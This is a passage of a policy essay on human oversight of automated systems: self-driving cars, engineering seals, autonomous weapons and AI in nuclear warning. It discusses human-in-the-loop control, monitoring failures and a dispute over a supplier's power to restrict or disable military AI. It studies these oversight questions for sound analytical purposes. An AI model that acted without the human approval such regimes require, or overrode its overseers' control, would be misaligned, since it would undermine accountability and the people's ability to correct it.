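| 2.6 | It classed her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classed her as "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognised a bicycle in its path, then held back for one second, a delay meant to prevent braking for false alarms |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow down |
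| 0.02 | Vasquez took the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she would keep walking. It also had no provision for pedestrians who crossed the road outside a crosswalk. Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the software was driving.

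A rough calculation shows what an attentive driver could have done. At 44 mph, a car covers 19.7 metres a second. With 1.5 seconds to react and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in

19.7 × 1.5 + 19.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 57 metres

which is 2.9 seconds of travel. The radar detected Herzberg almost twice as far away. But Vasquez was looking down, where her phone was, and looked up about one second before the impact.

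The investigators concluded that the test driver would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe if she had been watching the road, and gave her distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its test drivers weakly and failing to guard against complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and it rarely reviewed recordings from the driver-facing camera. Arizona had not required approval of the car's design or Uber's safety plans.

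In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum.

Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone describes part of this outcome. Vasquez had a job that people do badly even when motivated, and only she was convicted of a crime. But she had working controls and the authority to use them, and she probably would have had enough time if she had been watching. Blaming her seems fair in itself, but it is unfair that nobody who designed her job faced charges.

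Civil courts can divide the blame more evenly. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash that happened after a driver using Autopilot looked away to find his phone. It held the driver 67% responsible and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

### Making the company the driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to prevent another case like Tempe by setting out in advance when the person in the driving seat stops being responsible. The government may authorise a car as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. The safety principles used in that test must aim for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver meets.

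Each authorised car has an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. The regulator can fine the company, require it to fix a fault, or suspend the authorisation. Withholding safety information from the regulator, or giving it false safety information, can be a crime.

The person in the driver's seat becomes a *user-in-charge*. While the system drives, they can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance, and must take over if the car signals them to. They are legally protected during a transition period after the signal. The length of that period matters a great deal because, as Air France 447 showed, someone can take the controls at once and still not understand what is happening. For vehicles with no user-in-charge, such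 as driverless taxis, a licensed operator takes on the duties a person on board would have had.

If the car injures someone while driving itself, an earlier law, from 2018, requires the insurer to pay first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to work out whether a sensor or a line of code caused the crash.

This keeps the driver's responsibility within their authority and ability. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car as self-driving without authorisation, so that buyers don't stop supervising a car that needs supervision. Much depends on how well the regulator can judge a company's evidence, as the FAA found with the 737 MAX. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot schemes for driverless taxis and buses before that.

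### Taxis with nobody at the wheel

Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities. Waymo, the largest US operator, has staff who can advise a car when its software requests help, for instance with getting round an obstruction. They don't steer the car remotely, and the software may or may not follow their advice. The car drives most of the time without any advice, and no one approves its turns or monitors each journey, ready to brake.

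Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of such driving, up to January 2025, with estimated crash rates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The study comes from the company, and comparisons with human drivers depend on estimates of how many crashes go unreported, but differences this large are hard to explain by those problems alone.

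The distance was too short for a useful comparison of deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so an average driver covering the same distance would be expected to have

56.7 × 1.2 / 100 ≈ 0.7 deaths

Driverless cars also fail in ways that individual drivers don't. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars after some had driven past stopped school buses. A software fault can affect every car in a fleet, unlike one driver's bad habit. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and many cars sent requests for staff to confirm what to do. Waymo said the surge in requests delayed the answers, and stopped cars blocked streets. An operator monitoring ten microreactors could face a similar backlog if a storm caused several to need attention at once.

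Stopping isn't always safe either. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over. A person on board would very probably have realised that she was under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The company later admitted leaving the dragging out of a report to federal regulators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

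In the United States, companies don't need federal approval before using the software that drives a driverless car. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, though some states, including California, also require permits. For years, California police had nobody to fine when a driverless car broke a traffic rule. A law that took effect in July 2026 lets them send the manufacturer a notice instead.

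### The engineer's seal

In the US, plans for a bridge or public building generally need the seal of a licensed professional engineer. State boards issue the licences and can revoke them. Engineers may seal only work that they are competent to judge and that they prepared or had in their *responsible charge*. State laws commonly define responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision.

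The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) interprets "responsible charge" strictly. The engineer must be involved from conception to completion and make the engineering decisions or direct those who do. In its view, reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design does not qualify.

This is the strictest rule on AI-written work in any of these fields. If an LLM produces a complete analysis and an engineer then checks it, however carefully, NSPE's definition suggests that she shouldn't seal it. If she instead chooses the assumptions, decides which failures matter and has the LLM write up her decisions, she is much like an engineer directing a junior colleague.

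NSPE's ethics board applied the rule to AI in a 2024 opinion about a fictional engineer. He used AI to draft a report and to help produce design documents, which he reviewed only quickly. The design documents contained wrong dimensions and left out safety features. The board found that he had acted unethically by sealing the designs without keeping responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of AI itself. The same year, the American Society of Civil Engineers took the similar position that AI can't be held accountable and can't replace an engineer's judgement.

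Engineers sometimes have to take over work they didn't supervise, for instance when a colleague dies. Under Florida's rule, the new engineer needn't redraw the plans but must be able to show that they have rethought and reworked the whole design. A nuclear engineer who adopts an AI-drafted argument could similarly keep a record showing that they have rethought and reworked all of it.

An engineer's seal on a drawing doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the design. In 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. The steel fabricator replaced each rod with two shorter ones, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineers approved the drawings without calculating whether the connections would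 hold. The fabricator believed the engineers had done that calculation, and the engineers believed it was the fabricator's job.

Missouri revoked the licences of the engineer who had sealed the drawings and his project engineer. The engineer who had sealed them could not pass the responsibility to the fabricator. Because engineers can lose their licences, they have a strong reason to refuse to seal drawings, though an employee who refuses may lose their job. Clients and victims usually claim against the engineering firm and its insurer.

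The rule has a large gap, because most states exempt many engineers who work for manufacturers. Boeing's engineers didn't need to be licensed to design MCAS. In nuclear power, the American code for pressure equipment requires a qualified engineer to certify certain design documents, but no single engineer seals a plant's whole safety analysis.

### Is moving away from humans in the loop unheard of?

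Khlaaf told 404 Media that the effort to move away from humans in the loop, with AI-generated safety analysis and less than 5% human intervention, was "unheard of" in other safety-critical systems. The table compares who does what in each field.

| Field | Approval of each action | Supervision | Approval of the design | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software advising US clinicians | The clinician | The clinician and hospital | FDA, unless the clinician can review the basis | The clinician or hospital, sometimes the maker |
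| Breast screening in MASAI | Radiologists decide on recall, but nobody approves the AI's choice of one reader or two | The screening service | Device rules cover the software, and researchers set the threshold | Patient insurance |
| EU medicine manufacture | The Qualified Person, for each batch | The manufacturer's quality staff | Medicines regulators | Usually the manufacturer |
| Airliners | Nobody, for most control movements | Two pilots | FAA or EASA, with some work delegated | Usually the airline first, then the manufacturer |
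| Uber's test car, 2018 | Nobody | One employee | Uber alone | Uber settled, and the employee was convicted |
| Self-driving cars under the UK Act | Nobody | Nobody has to watch, but any user-in-charge must respond to a request | The government | The insurer first, which can recover from the company |
| US driverless taxis | Nobody, for most decisions | Remote staff, when the car asks | The company, with permits in some states | Mostly the company |
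| US building and bridge design | The engineer seals the documents | The engineer in responsible charge | The same engineer, then usually a public authority | The engineering firm, and the engineer's licence |
| Nuclear power | The crew for manual actions, nobody for automatic shutdown | Licensed operators | The nuclear regulator | The licensee, almost exclusively in many countries |

The claim is wrong as a statement about operating machines. Driverless taxis operate without a human approving their actions, and largely without one supervising them, and Parliament has passed a law to allow the same in Britain. In the MASAI trial, AI reduced the number of human readings by 44% without making screening detectably worse. Automatic systems in airliners and reactors have long acted without human approval when there are only seconds to respond and approval would take too long.

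Khlaaf's claim about the analysis is better supported. None of these rules allows an AI-written safety argument unless a person is responsible for it. NSPE would reject a review that begins after the work is finished, the draft Annex 22 would keep LLMs out of critical uses, and aviation rules require full verification of an unqualified tool's output. US driverless taxis come closest to an exception because the company largely approves its own design, but its engineers still have to make the case for safety. Khlaaf's claim was also about two changes happening together, and no case in the table shows a field both reducing the number of people who run a machine and letting generative AI write the argument that the reduction is safe.

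Driverless taxis are also a poor precedent for a reactor. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because crashes are common enough to count. Suppose each reactor had a core-damage accident once in 10,000 years of operation, on average. The 94 US reactors together would then have one about every 106 years (10,000 / 94), so nobody could learn from experience within a working lifetime whether a staffing change had doubled the risk. A taxi can usually stop at the side of the road, but a reactor's fuel still needs cooling after shutdown. A reactor accident can also force a whole region to evacuate, while a taxi crash harms a few people.

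Without such a record, a regulator has to rely mainly on the safety analysis to decide whether a plant can manage with fewer people. A plant that wants to follow the taxis' example in how it operates therefore has more reason to follow the engineers' rule in its analysis, by having people direct the reasoning from the start.

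## Keeping a human decision over weapons and nuclear launch

Campaigners first demanded meaningful human control over weapons, but the US has never adopted the phrase. Since 2012, its Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has instead required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

### Judgment or control

The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), ties that phrase to specific requirements. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request operator input. Its displays must show trained operators which actions are theirs and how to switch functions off. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development starts, and three must approve them again before troops receive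 them.

The directive does not require anyone to approve each target. It also waives the senior review for some weapons, including supervised ones that defend bases or ships against missiles that arrive too fast or too many at once.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon. The 2018 paper also says that judgment doesn't require manual control, only broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. This sensibly permits missile defences that nobody could operate by hand. Campaigners, the Red Cross and many governments prefer the word "control" to "judgment", because a person can exercise judgment once, at the start, and then be unable to change anything.

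Suppose a commander sends a drone to spend three hours finding and attacking tanks in a valley. She knows the weapon and has good reason to think there are no civilians there. That may be enough to satisfy the US wording. Two hours later, a bus full of refugees stops beside a tank. Under Article 36's requirements, someone would have to consider that particular attack and might see the bus. But a drone that needs approval can't attack if the enemy jams its radio link, which is one reason armed forces resist requiring approval.

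Some governments use both ideas. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, British rules require "appropriate human oversight", while wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control", achieved through involvement that suits the context. A government can therefore adopt the campaigners' word "meaningful" and still decide for itself how much control is enough.

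Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the US had missed an opportunity to clear up the directive's ambiguities. They remain unclear in practice because the department has said little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). One official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is wrong in the strict sense, because the directive allows weapons that select and attack targets without further approval.

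### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the crew. They sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply, probably because its transponder had failed. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked a full picture of the airspace. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide and that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. It concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

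On 2 April, another battery's computer showed an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge ordered the crew to bring the launchers from standby to ready. The system was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready it fired without anyone separately deciding to, and hit a US Navy F/A-18.

A US Defense Science Board review put the number of Iraqi ballistic missile attacks at nine, and the number of coalition flights at about 41,000. These numbers make even a small error rate dangerous. If the computer mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones:

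4.1 / (4.1 + 9) ≈ 31%

Although the system classified 99.99% of flights correctly, nearly a third of its warnings would be about friendly aircraft. A crew trained to trust it would have no reason to expect so many false warnings.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the Army for many years, put much of the blame for the shootdowns on the Army's uncritical trust in automation. Tests had already shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but the Army had not dealt with the problem properly. Crews learned drills more than judgement and lacked the expertise and experience to question what they saw. He also thought people are badly suited to supervising a system that rarely needs them, so telling crews to be more careful would not be enough.

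The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had authority, a working control and responsibility for the result, which are all on the checklist for human control. But they had only a minute to decide and knew little about how the computer could be wrong. Their approval was required, yet it gave the Tornado almost no protection.

### What Petrov's decision proves

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of a person correctly rejecting a machine's warning. On 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when satellites reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

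Petrov later said that he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had faults, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Unlike the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado, he had a second source of evidence and a specific reason to doubt the satellite warning.

The case proves less than people often claim. Petrov could not launch anything, and the commanders above him might have rejected the warning anyway. By his own account, he was far from certain. An officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would also have been right that night. If the US had started a war with a small strike, Petrov's expectation of a large one would have misled him.

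People can also misread correct information from a machine. In 1988, the computers on the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The ship shot it down, killing 290 people. Human judgement is a useful safeguard if the person has independent evidence and enough time to consider it, but neither the Petrov incident nor the Vincennes incident is evidence that people are generally better than machines at recognising an attack.

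### A directive under revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. Officials were still working on the update later in September, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text still appears to apply.

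In April, the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop, so this would be a move to human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

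The department also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command will be under pressure to field large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons quickly, and a few operators can't consider each target carefully if they are overseeing hundreds of drones.

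A Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the department's current wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would stop the department from dropping the phrase on its own, but it would not settle what the phrase means.

Software that finds targets may matter as much to human control as the weapon itself. The directive leaves out systems that are not weapons, so a program that recommends 200 targets a day to commanders could fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain from detection to attack should count as a weapon system. The distinction between weapons and targeting software resembles the one between operating a reactor and analysing its safety. An officer who approves each of 200 strikes has little control over them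 if she can't examine why the program recommended those targets.

There is little evidence on whether military AI projects follow existing guidance, and it is not very reassuring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 military AI projects for a report published in October. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials reported requirements out of line with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once troops were using it. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but someone has to monitor a system to notice that it no longer works as tested.

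### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over who may set limits on military AI. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk. By the start of October, a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline carried by C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

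Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon answered that the law already limits what it can do, and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate. Each side has a point. A supplier often knows best where its model fails, and the tracing condition requires that this knowledge reach whoever accepts responsibility. But if a supplier could switch off a model in the middle of an operation, it would have authority over the outcome without being accountable for it.

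A government could accept a company's power to refuse beforehand to supply a model for a certain use, but not a power to disable the model during a battle, when commanders would not be free to find another tool. The June memorandum rules out the second power by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

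OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and published part of it. The published part bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction is weaker than it seems because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires only the level of human judgment the Pentagon considers appropriate, not human control over each attack.

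### The UN talks

An international agreement could set a common standard, but governments still disagree about whether to have one. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Experts met in Geneva in September 2026 to work on a draft. On the last day, the US and Russia spent about 15 hours pressing for changes, Adevărul reports. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* says the cuts included a requirement for a person to verify AI-selected targets before a strike. The words "predictably" and "reliably" were also cut. Losing those words may matter more than losing the human check, because nobody can exercise much judgement over a weapon whose behaviour they can't predict.

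The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in a compromise on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

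The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement". It is at least the first time the members have agreed to draft an instrument instead of only discussing one. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which called it a "watered-down mandate", and other critics who saw little more than two further years of talks. The critics' fear is reasonable, since the same countries can block a strong text in 2028. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for the treaty banning landmines. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. A treaty without the main military powers wouldn't bind them, though it might make some weapons harder to sell or defend in public.

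### What governments have promised about nuclear launch

Governments agree more readily about nuclear weapons, partly because they promise less. A promise that a person will decide whether to launch doesn't cover who or what decides that an attack is under way. Chin and colleagues divide control into sensing, decision-making and intervention. A government could hand all of the sensing to AI and still keep its promise.

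| Commitment | Launch decision | Warning and analysis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, 2022 | Human control | Covered: human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision | Political promise |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Political statement |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out the president's decision | Not mentioned, though the section covers checking that orders are genuine | Statement of policy in law |
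| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Human control and oversight | Covers command, control and communication systems that use AI | Not binding |

The word "informing" makes the 2022 promise much broader than the 2024 statement. The US statute only declares a policy, which is weaker than a ban. A 2023 bill to prohibit spending on launches by autonomous AI did not become law.

The Biden administration's 2024 rules on AI in national security also barred agencies from removing the human in the loop for actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decision. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded the earlier memorandum behind those rules and its "associated guidance", so that prohibition seems to have lapsed, unless newer or classified guidance restores it. The 2022 promise and the statute don't depend on the rescinded memorandum.

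In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, 115 countries voted for the UN resolution, 8 voted against and 44 abstained. The US, the UK, France and Russia voted against it. The vote suggests that the three Western states will resist outside scrutiny of how they keep their promise of human control. It doesn't show that they have abandoned that promise, because a government can support human control and still object to other countries telling it how to run its command systems.

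Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not joined the 2022 commitment. Russia inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, designed to allow retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. According to former officers, once leaders had activated Perimeter, it would monitor for signs of nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the command. If it detected both, it would pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker. These officers would make the final decision, but they might know only that the system's conditions had been met.

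### Whether AI in warning systems leaves anything to decide

Critics of AI in nuclear warning fear that a president could end up in the same position as those officers. If a program rates an attack as 97% certain with six minutes left, a president who can't check the figure may feel there is only one possible response.

Better accuracy does not remove this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million and that the system would always detect it. If it also raises one false alarm every 10 years, or 3,650 days, the chance that an alarm is real is

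(1/1,000,000) / (1/1,000,000 + 1/3,650) ≈ 0.4%

If AI reduces false alarms to one in 100 years, the chance that an alarm is real rises to only about 3.5%. But officers could serve a whole career without seeing a false alarm, and might be much more willing to believe the first one. In a crisis, a real attack is more likely, so an alarm is more likely to be real. Leaders would also find it hardest to dismiss an alarm then.

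A second, independent sensor helps far more. If a radar wrongly confirms a false alarm only one time in 1,000, its confirmation raises the chance of a real attack from 0.4% to about 78%. If the radar detects nothing, that is a very good reason to wait. The US has long looked for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, usually satellites and radar. AI could weaken this protection if one program interpreted both, because a single flaw could make both appear to show an attack.

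Supporters answer that AI can give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, assessing the warning takes 10, reaching and briefing the president takes 5, and sending an order takes 5. That leaves 10 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to 4 minutes, the president has 16. AI could also detect signs that a launch is only a test or that a sensor is faulty. A government that refused these advantages might leave its president to decide in a hurry with worse information.

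The extra six minutes are useful only if someone can look for evidence in that time that doesn't come from the same program. They could also disappear if AI makes it easier to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, because that enemy may fear losing them and plan to launch sooner.

The case for AI is therefore stronger when it works as an additional check than when it combines all the evidence into one assessment. To keep the 2022 promise on "informing" the decision, a government would need officers who can see the separate satellite and radar readings, explain how the assessment follows from them, and report any disagreement directly to the president.

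Planted false alarms could test whether officers do this, but only on equipment kept entirely separate from the live system. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers at the US air defence headquarters, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of one.
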